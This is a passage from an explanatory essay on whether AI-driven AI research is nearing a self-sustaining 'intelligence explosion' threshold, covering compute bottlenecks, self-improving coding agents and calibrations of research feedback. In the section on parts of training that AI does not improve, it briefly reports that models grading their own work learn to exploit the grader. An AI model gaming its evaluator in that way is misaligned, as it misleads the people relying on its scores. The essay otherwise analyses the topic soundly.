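The system starts well above the threshold and falls back below it at A = 9. By A = 81 its growth rate is no higher than at the start, and it keeps falling after that. If A starts out growing at 50 per cent a year, it reaches 81 after 6.4 years, more than two years sooner than the 8.8 years it would take at a steady 50 per cent. If AI could do the human steps too, it would take 3.6 years.

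This calculation assumes that the list of human tasks never gets shorter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. In the example, greater efficiency raises A, while greater capability shrinks the tenth that people still do. If AI took over nine tenths of the human tasks, the limit on research speed would rise from ten times to a hundred times.

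The paper also objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. This seems implausible, and if it is false, running more copies of an AI that lacks some ability won't remove the bottleneck. Progress then depends on how quickly AI acquires the missing abilities, which faster software may do little to speed up.

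### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI could do all the thinking, researchers would still have to test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists the need for computing power, along with limited training data, among the reasons software progress might slow even with automated researchers. How much this need matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments.

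Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits the whole process.

Let K be computing for experiments, L research labour and F the research effort they produce together. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 gives F = 2/(1/K + 1/L), an elasticity of 1 gives F = √(KL), and an elasticity of 2 gives F = (½√K + ½√L)². The next table keeps K at 1 and increases only L.

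| Labour, L | Effort at elasticity 0.5 | Effort at elasticity 1 | Effort at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

When research labour and computing power are complements, a thousand times as many researchers can achieve less than twice as much. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the threshold for explosive growth when AI can replace human researchers and computing power is fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is above 1, the long-run condition is the familiar λ > β. If it is exactly 1, λ is first multiplied by labour's weight. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and equal weights, r falls from 1.2 to 0.6, so the loop is subcritical.

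Below 1, explosive growth requires a negative β, meaning each discovery makes the next easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

Substitution doesn't guarantee a supercritical start either. With the same λ and β and an elasticity of 2, the loop starts subcritical and crosses the threshold only after labour has grown 25-fold, because labour's contribution to research effort rises gradually.

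### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of four AI companies. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their main estimates use 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

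The headcounts came from a business database, and the prices of computing came from the rental rates of AI chips. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The only source on research computing was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it in 2024 as on training. That ratio was applied to all four companies in every year.

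Their first specification measures K as the raw amount of computing and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. The second measures K as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more labour adds nothing without more experiments.

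The results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages while the largest models became much bigger. Companies bought far more computation as its price fell, which looks like substitution when the input is measured in computation. But training runs grew faster than prices fell, so when the input is measured in large experiments, it became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still didn't switch much from experiments to people, which looks like a lack of substitutes.

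The second result may largely reflect the assumption that research computing is always a third of training computing. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments never changes, so the ratio of experiments to staff changes only when headcount does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development computing and final training runs only 10. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

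The first result isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, it fell to 0.89, about one standard error below 1. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters a great deal for the threshold. The study is most useful for showing that we need to find out whether researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale.

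Researchers who can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many on the same computers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant advantage like this doesn't change the threshold. But if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments would grow with capability, and the bottleneck would ease.

### Parts of training that AI does not improve

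AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI improves only the second process and A₁ stays at 1. Raising A₂ from 1 to 100 then raises A only from 0.5 to 0.99, and half of the total possible gain arrives by the time A₂ reaches 3. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ is 1/(1 + A₂), which falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 over the same range, so after a hundredfold improvement in the second process, almost no feedback passes through it.

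Individual algorithms can also have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that does the calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses half of the chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. If the second process had that ceiling, A would stop at 0.67. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to, so the effect of ceilings depends on which algorithms AI is good at improving.

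Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as speeding up a finished model, and less with work that is hard to check, such as designing a new architecture. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds a similar pattern in models that train on their own output. Such training works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but works less well where no such check exists. Models that grade their own work also learn to exploit the grader. Progress on the easily checked parts of AI development may therefore be fast until the other parts limit it.

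Computing power for training can also become a bottleneck if the best algorithms only help large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises C from 100 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until T increases, so the feedback from algorithms to capability stops. They cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. The real dependence on size is presumably milder than in the formula.

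Data is a harder case to judge. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They suggest filtering the text used early in training gives a one-time boost. Developers might keep expanding later training data for longer, using AI to help produce it.

### A frontier that gets harder to approach

Burtsev models a ceiling on a whole line of research. His capability scale x runs from 0 today to a limit of 1, and without feedback the rate of progress is proportional to (1 − x)². At x = 0.5, the same effort achieves a quarter of what it did at the start, and at x = 0.8 only 4 per cent. The corresponding hardening is

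σ = 2/(1 − x)

The value of σ is 2 at the start, 4 at x = 0.5 and 20 at x = 0.9, and it goes to infinity at the limit. The feedback, χa, can't exceed the constant a, because the fraction χ is at most 1. The reproduction number χa/σ therefore falls towards zero near the limit, however large a is.

Burtsev also assumes that χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as capability grows. In the scenario that barely becomes supercritical, where a = 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises just above the threshold of 1, and then falls back to about 0.75 at x = 0.5, the level he uses for human-level AI.

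Burtsev chose these parameters himself and writes that no direct estimates exist for the strength of the feedback, how quickly χ rises or the exponent of 2. He set the overall pace so that human-level AI arrives in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. Even the 72 years from human-level AI to superintelligence without feedback depend on where he put the marks. If he had put superintelligence at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the interval would be 32 years, and at 0.9 it would be 192 years.

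The limit may also move. Burtsev regards it as the limit of one research paradigm, which a new architecture or theoretical insight could extend. Suppose a breakthrough doubles it from 1 to 2 when x is 0.8. With a = 3, the reproduction number jumps from 0.3 to 1.8, so a system that had dropped far below the threshold is now above it. AI progress could thus come in several spurts, each ending when the opportunities of its paradigm run short.

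He treats hardware shortages differently, as a limit on which capabilities developers can deploy. In one example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and the available computing grows by about 28 per cent a year. If developers have twice the computing that human-level AI needs when it arrives, they have to wait about 15.6 years for enough hardware for superintelligence, although in the a = 3 scenario the software would be ready in 11.8. The shortage doesn't change the reproduction number at each level of capability, so the delay is not evidence that the feedback has weakened.

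### Gains in working self-improvement loops

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* applies the idea of a movable limit to agents that rewrite their own code. The 2026 paper finds that improvement saturates if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed and quality has an upper bound. The set has to keep expanding to avoid saturation. Freezing the underlying model doesn't necessarily stop the set from expanding, because an agent can write itself new tools while it works. The loops developers have run so far keep some part of the system fixed, and the limit on improvement depends on which part.

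In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools and instructions for using them. In each iteration, an agent examined its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The researchers tested the resulting agent and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. Later iterations could start from any agent in the archive, including mediocre ones. The underlying language model never changed.

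After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, up from 20 per cent at the start. The average gain was about 0.4 percentage points per iteration. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents' new features included more precise editing tools and a routine that tries several solutions and picks the best.

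A control run comes closer to measuring feedback. The original agent made all the changes, so improvements never reached the part of the system that does the improving. Scores rose early but quickly levelled off below those of the full system, which suggests that better agents made better changes.

This is evidence of feedback, but it doesn't show that the feedback is above the critical value, since a subcritical loop would also outperform one with no feedback. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and they note that the frozen model limits what the agents can do.

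*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading AI models more freedom. Each acted as a researcher, with 24 hours and four chips to improve a small AI agent. The researchers could retrain the agent's model and rewrite its harness, the code that connects the model to its tools. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, raised the agent's average score on unseen tasks from about 1 to 31 per cent. A version of the agent's model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions scored 37 per cent with a ready-made harness.

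These gains levelled off. In runs that improved the agent, the first new version typically delivered about three quarters of the total gain, and it was the largest step in 25 of the 28 runs that Xiao and colleagues examined. In the longer runs, new records became less than half as frequent in the later part. If each gain were a fixed fraction of the one before, a first step of three quarters of the total would imply a fraction of only 0.25.

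That fraction isn't k for AI research, however, because Astra was improving a much smaller system and stayed the same itself, like the original agent in the control run for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The experiment therefore mostly measures how quickly improvements get harder to find for a researcher of fixed ability. Measuring feedback would require letting the improved agent do the next round of research.

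The runs did show that improvements can undo one another, an obstacle that a closed loop would also face. In one Astra run, retraining let the agent solve five more tasks. Astra then revised the harness, and with the new harness the retrained model solved four fewer tasks than the original model. More retraining restored the advantage. Across 35 agents with retrained models, switching to the ready-made harness cut the average score from 19.8 to 2.6 per cent, although the same switch helped models that had not been retrained for another harness. In Burtsev's terms, this lowers χ, because part of each gain disappears when developers change something else.

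Whitfill and Wu report that discoveries by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for finding better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Judging by this figure, the feedback loop exists but is weak, since halving training time would take 69 such cuts in a row. A single cut also doesn't show whether faster training led to any further discoveries.

Such a loop can also appear to plateau because of the test used to measure it. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains a model and changes what it measures when the smoothed improvement per unit of added data stays below a set level for several rounds. It moves from a finer diagnosis of errors to harder problems and then to related tasks, because the old measure may no longer reveal what the model still lacks. A flat score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the loop has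 stopped producing improvements.

### Whether money can remove the bottlenecks

Most of these arguments hold hardware, data or staff fixed, but in practice more capable AI earns more money, which buys more of all three. Cunningham and colleagues model economic loops in which the money can come from the output of the whole economy or from a single company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop inside companies is already active.

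Money could greatly ease the bottleneck in experiments by buying more computing power. In the case with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour raised research effort only to 1.98. If computing power also grows tenfold, effort rises to 18. Once labour is abundant, effort grows about as fast as computing, so the strength of the loop depends on how much extra computing each improvement in AI brings in. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and ignoring the time it takes to build anything, the loop is supercritical if a 1 per cent rise in A eventually leads to more than 0.83 per cent more computing for experiments.

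An economic loop could be supercritical even without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment grows in proportion to output. Suppose that 1 per cent more training computing power and data makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable. The loop would sustain itself if each 1 per cent gain in capability raised output by more than 2 per cent. There is little evidence on how much capability gains raise output. The full condition also depends on five elasticities that aren't needed for the software loop.

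Economic loops are slower than software loops, and they work less well for an industry than for a single company. One company can buy more chips at the going price, but if every company tries to, the price rises. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility of "running out of GDP", where productivity grows too slowly to pay for ever larger investments. Money also doesn't always overcome local opposition, which they say led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

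For now, AI computing capacity is growing fast regardless of how strong these loops are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year worldwide. At that rate, a bottleneck in computing would still leave room for very rapid progress, though the pace would depend on continued investment. They note that AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. The economic loop therefore depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken quickly if those expectations fell, even while the models kept improving.

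## Measuring whether AI research is above the threshold

Determining whether AI research is above the threshold requires measuring how capable AI systems are, how fast their algorithms improve and how much research goes into improving them. None of these has a unit as obvious as the counts per minute from Fermi's foil, so researchers have to choose scales and proxies. Some of those choices determine whether the result comes out above or below the threshold.

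### What a change of scale alters

Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. The scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, this progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and it is unclear which description is better.

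That is a problem for a threshold at p = 1, which separates slower-than-exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth. Some changes of scale leave the exponent on the same side of 1. If dA/dt = cA^p and someone records B = A^m instead, with m positive, the exponent for B is 1 + (p − 1)/m, which is above 1 exactly when p is. For example, squaring a score turns an exponent of 1.1 into 1.05 and one of 0.9 into 0.95.

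Taking the logarithm of A changes whether growth appears to accelerate. With p = 1.1, the percentage growth of A rises from the start, but the percentage growth of ln A falls until A reaches about 22,000 and then rises. A researcher who plotted ln A would therefore report a slowdown for a long time.

Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity at the same time. But an infinity can still be an artefact of the measure. For example, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite when a system merely stops making mistakes. Ord compares this to an infinity in the early mathematics of black holes, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

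As explained earlier, the strength of a feedback loop doesn't depend on the scale of the capability score used in it. This helps when the score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, so steady exponential growth means gaining a constant number of ECI points a year, and acceleration means gaining more points each year than the year before.

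### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A measurement scale can also make a threshold appear where none exists. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities of language models. On some tasks, small models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did well, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the jump. This looked like a level threshold, and some people took it as a reason to expect sudden jumps in AI generally.

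Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the metric often produced the jump. Suppose a ten-symbol answer scores only if every symbol is right. A model that gets each symbol right half the time scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per symbol it scores 11 per cent, at 90 per cent it scores 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 90 per cent. Accuracy per symbol can therefore rise smoothly while the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. When they gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became gradual curves. They also deliberately produced "emergence" in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

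The metric doesn't explain every case. Later work found abilities on which models perform no better than chance until their general error in predicting text falls below some level, even with a metric that gives partial credit. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that models trained in the same way, apart from their random starting values, could show either a jump or a smooth rise. They suggested that the chance of a training run picking up the ability changes gradually with model size. The dispute is now about what causes the remaining jumps, rather than whether all jumps are illusions.

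An all-or-nothing metric may sometimes be the right one for self-improvement. If an experiment has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes 8 per cent of its experiments, and one at 99.5 per cent finishes 78 per cent. Smooth progress in the agent could then cause a steep rise in useful research, and therefore in the feedback that drives further improvement. But a jump in a test score, even if it reflects a sudden gain in ability, doesn't show how much the new ability contributes to the next improvement.

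### Estimates of r from past research

The returns to research, r, can be estimated from historical data as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In Forethought's 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the most weight to a study by Epoch AI of image recognition between 2012 and 2022. The computing needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, and the study used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort. Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. If efficiency and research effort both grew steadily, an r of 1.4 means that research effort doubled about every 12.6 months.

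Epoch's central estimates of r for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, which gives an r of 4. They advised treating this estimate with particular caution.

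Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures upwards. Combining better training algorithms with improvements made after training and ways of running models faster might raise r by up to a factor of two. The estimates also leave out most gains in what AI can do, as opposed to how efficiently it does it, and they thought these might plausibly double r again. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

All of this progress took place while computers were getting faster and more numerous, and the extra computing may have caused much of it. Researchers may have made the easy discoveries at each new scale of computing, which they couldn't keep doing with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson then lowered their guess for fixed hardware to about 0.5 to 2.

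Outcomes differ greatly across that range. In Forethought's toy model, if the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, ten doublings take 3.3 months at r = 2 and 85 years at r = 0.5. Eth and Davidson concluded that a software-driven explosion was "at least decently likely" if nothing else prevented it, and that nobody could be confident either way.

Eth and Davidson acknowledged that Epoch measured the efficiency of training, while the toy model needs the efficiency of running AI researchers, and that a count of researchers misses changes in their quality. They also thought the assumed relation, a fixed number of doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, could plausibly be an artefact. They also noted that a past value of r above 1 may not last, because r must eventually fall, reaching zero at whatever limit fixed hardware imposes.

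The factor-of-two adjustments seem to me the least secure part of an otherwise careful estimate, because they rest on judgement and account for most of the difference between 1.4 and 4.

### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to compare the feedback with its critical value. They write the condition as a product of three elasticities, which must exceed 1:

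return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

The return to research is again r, but research effort now includes computing as well as people. If growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples every year. On the assumption that effort also triples every year, r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

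The assumption about effort is reasonable. Growth in effort is the average growth of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending, because a company that spends well puts more money into the inputs that add more research. One study estimated that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff is a third of spending and grows 2.5-fold a year, while computing is the rest and grows 3.3-fold, effort grows almost exactly threefold.

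The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5, the slope of a line through models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute. Tripling training compute therefore adds about 7 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The two slopes could differ if better algorithms mainly help large models, as some evidence suggests.

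With 1 and 6.5 filled in, the remaining elasticity has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154. One extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. (The exact figure is nearer 17, because elasticities work on a logarithmic scale.) Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

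The estimate of the actual gain, 9 per cent a point, comes from a difference in model scores and a reported rise in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4.

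Multiplying the three elasticities gives a feedback of 0.56, against a critical value of 1. Converting the ECI gain into training compute gives the same figure. At a slope of 6.5, a gain of 16 points is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 11.7. Research productivity would have had to rise by the same factor to reach the critical value, but it rose fourfold at most. The ratio of the logarithms, ln 4/ln 11.7, is 0.56.

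### How much the 9 per cent can bear

The fourfold gain and the 16 points are for different models. The gain per point is 7 per cent if Mythos Preview is 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12 per cent if it is 12 points above, both of which are below 15 per cent.

The fourfold figure is also probably too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports it as the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Research also needs computing, so a gain in what people produce leads to a smaller gain in research. If people account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their work raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per ECI point.

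An average can hide a recent change, though, and this matters more than the other problems because it could mean the current gain is above the threshold. If AI had made no difference over the first eight of the 16 points and produced the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

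Their paper also provides the inputs for a second estimate. It equates a more capable AI researcher with a larger number of less capable ones, and older studies imply that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI. To reach 0.154, this share would have to be about half if the figure is 30 per cent, and even the whole budget would not be enough if it is 15 per cent. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but its current size is unclear.

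An experiment by METR suggests that spending more on AI agents to do research soon stops helping. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human work on this task costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup. The agents found low-cost improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from a single run on one task.

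In its note on the paper, METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The calibration is still useful because it shows which number would change the conclusion about whether AI research is above the threshold.

### Changing one input at a time

Of the inputs, published estimates disagree most on the rate of algorithmic progress. Besides the 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year already given for the first stage of training, they include 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process. The table shows the calculation repeated with one change at a time.

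| Change | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows twofold a year | 1.58 | 10% | 0.89 |
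| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 0.68 | 23% | 0.38 |
| AI has doubled productivity, not quadrupled it | 1.00 | 15% | 0.28 |

The conclusion reverses if progress is greater than about sevenfold. The highest published estimate is tenfold, so a reader who trusts it would conclude that AI research is already supercritical.

But these inputs can't really be varied independently, because together they predict how fast the ECI should rise. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency triples each year, a slope of 6.5 implies a gain of about 17 points a year, and if efficiency improves tenfold, it implies about 25. Anthropic's released models took more than a year to gain 16 points. If their actual pace was 13 points a year, tenfold efficiency progress would require a slope of about 3.4, and the feedback would then be 0.62, well below the threshold. So the reversal depends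 on keeping the slope at 6.5, which fits badly with tenfold progress.

The shortcut for estimating the return to research could also err in the other direction, because it assumes steady growth. If algorithmic progress is speeding up, its growth rate has not yet caught up with the recent increase in effort, and the shortcut underestimates the return.

With errors of this size, an estimate near 1 is weak evidence of whether AI research is above the threshold. Ord warns that the models are extremely sensitive near the threshold while measurements of capability are rough and noisy. He adds that an elasticity above 1 over some range is only limited evidence of an explosion.

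### The share of the work that AI does

Laboratories publish figures on automation more often than figures that can be used in the calibration. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

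The share of code written by AI is a poor measure even of how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose engineers wrote as many lines by hand as in 2024 and AI wrote the rest. With total output up eightfold, AI's share would be 87.5 per cent, even though it had not replaced any human-written lines. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

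In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the headline figure, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led 26 per cent of the work in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

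A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is very fast, but whether AI research is above the threshold depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research, which a share of tasks doesn't measure. If AI led 26 per cent of the work at two laboratories, a better model could still speed up research a lot at one and hardly at all at the other, where everyone is waiting for computing time.

The earlier formula for partial automation gives a rough estimate of how much this share speeds up research, assuming that AI does its tasks instantly and that human time is the only limit. Raising the share from 1 to 26 per cent then makes research about 34 per cent faster. If Claude gained six ECI points over those months, the speedup is about 5 per cent per point, a third of what the threshold requires. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because it leaves out both the help AI gives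 on tasks it doesn't lead and the time people spend supervising.

In the earlier model with interchangeable human and AI labour, AI's share of effective labour, rather than of tasks, determines whether research is above the threshold of 1/r. With the calibration's return of r = 1, that share would have to reach 100 per cent.

Scores on research tests also show large gains in ability, but they don't measure the effect on the next model. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and Anthropic says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, a model's suggested next step in a research session beat the researcher's own choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was about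 to go off course, so the test doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall.

### A doubling of the pace

Anthropic's criterion for a dangerous acceleration is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so that progress that used to take about two years takes one. This suits a threshold model better than the share of code written by AI, because it measures results.

The newest evidence comes from an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

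The estimate is almost equal to the criterion, and the interval includes values on both sides. Whether a little over a year counts as "sustained" depends on the definition. The change is also large compared with earlier expectations. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent, and skilled forecasters 8 per cent, that effective computing (training computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

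A doubled pace still does not prove that the loop is supercritical. When outside inputs grow steadily, a constant feedback of k makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − k) times as fast as those inputs would alone, so a rise in k from 0 to 0.5 eventually doubles the pace, which then stays constant. A system that has only just become supercritical may take years to double its pace. METR compared one period with another, and a single increase is consistent with either a subcritical or a supercritical loop. A pace that keeps rising when staff and computing grow no faster than before would indicate a supercritical loop.

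Training compute normally provides more than half of the growth in the ECI. If its growth did not change, the calibration's inputs imply that algorithms alone made up the difference, with their annual improvement rising from threefold to about thirtyfold. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the index also reflects improvements in data or tools that don't behave like extra training compute, or that the slope of 6.5 is wrong for recent models.

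METR also collected new productivity reports, in which staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The calibration requires almost exactly a twelvefold gain over 16 ECI points. The internal model is presumably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which case the average gain is still too small. The recent doubling is closer to what is required, and is enough if the internal model is less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, taking the reports at face value.

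These figures are hard to accept as stated. If staff are 12 times as productive but the company's models improve only 1.9 times as fast, then most of the extra output either doesn't contribute to better models or is limited by another bottleneck. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, so exaggeration and diminishing returns are the most likely explanations.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had redacted a lot, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

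### The missing numbers

Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most. Laboratories could publish how much computing power they used to train the models they have released since 2024, which would narrow the range of estimates for algorithmic progress. They could also publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research, and how fast each kind of spending is growing. These figures would give a much better estimate of the return to research than employee counts do.

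The effect of better models on research is harder to estimate from accounts. One easy way to estimate it is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would show whether computing power is about to limit progress, though they would be opinions.

A randomised trial would be better. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much research they complete. The number of researchers needed depends heavily on the gap between the models. If researchers' output has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, a trial meeting the usual statistical standards would need about 870 researchers in each group to distinguish a gain of 9 per cent per ECI point from one of 15 per cent using models one point apart. It would need about 35 in each group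 if the models were five points apart.

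## What makes a threshold claim testable, and the criticisms of vague ones

A randomised trial can settle a claim only if the claim predicts the result. Fermi's forecast for the Chicago pile met this condition because he specified the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself, and a few more days of stacking could have proved him wrong. Claims that AI is nearing a critical point are often less definite. Critics have attacked these claims for being vague, and the more definite ones for lacking evidence.

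### What a claim has to state

A threshold claim is testable if it states:

- the critical quantity and its unit
- the system whose feedback it describes
- the critical value, and why behaviour changes there
- how the system behaves below that value and above it
- how long after the crossing the change should become visible
- how to measure the quantity before the crossing
- which observations would count against the claim

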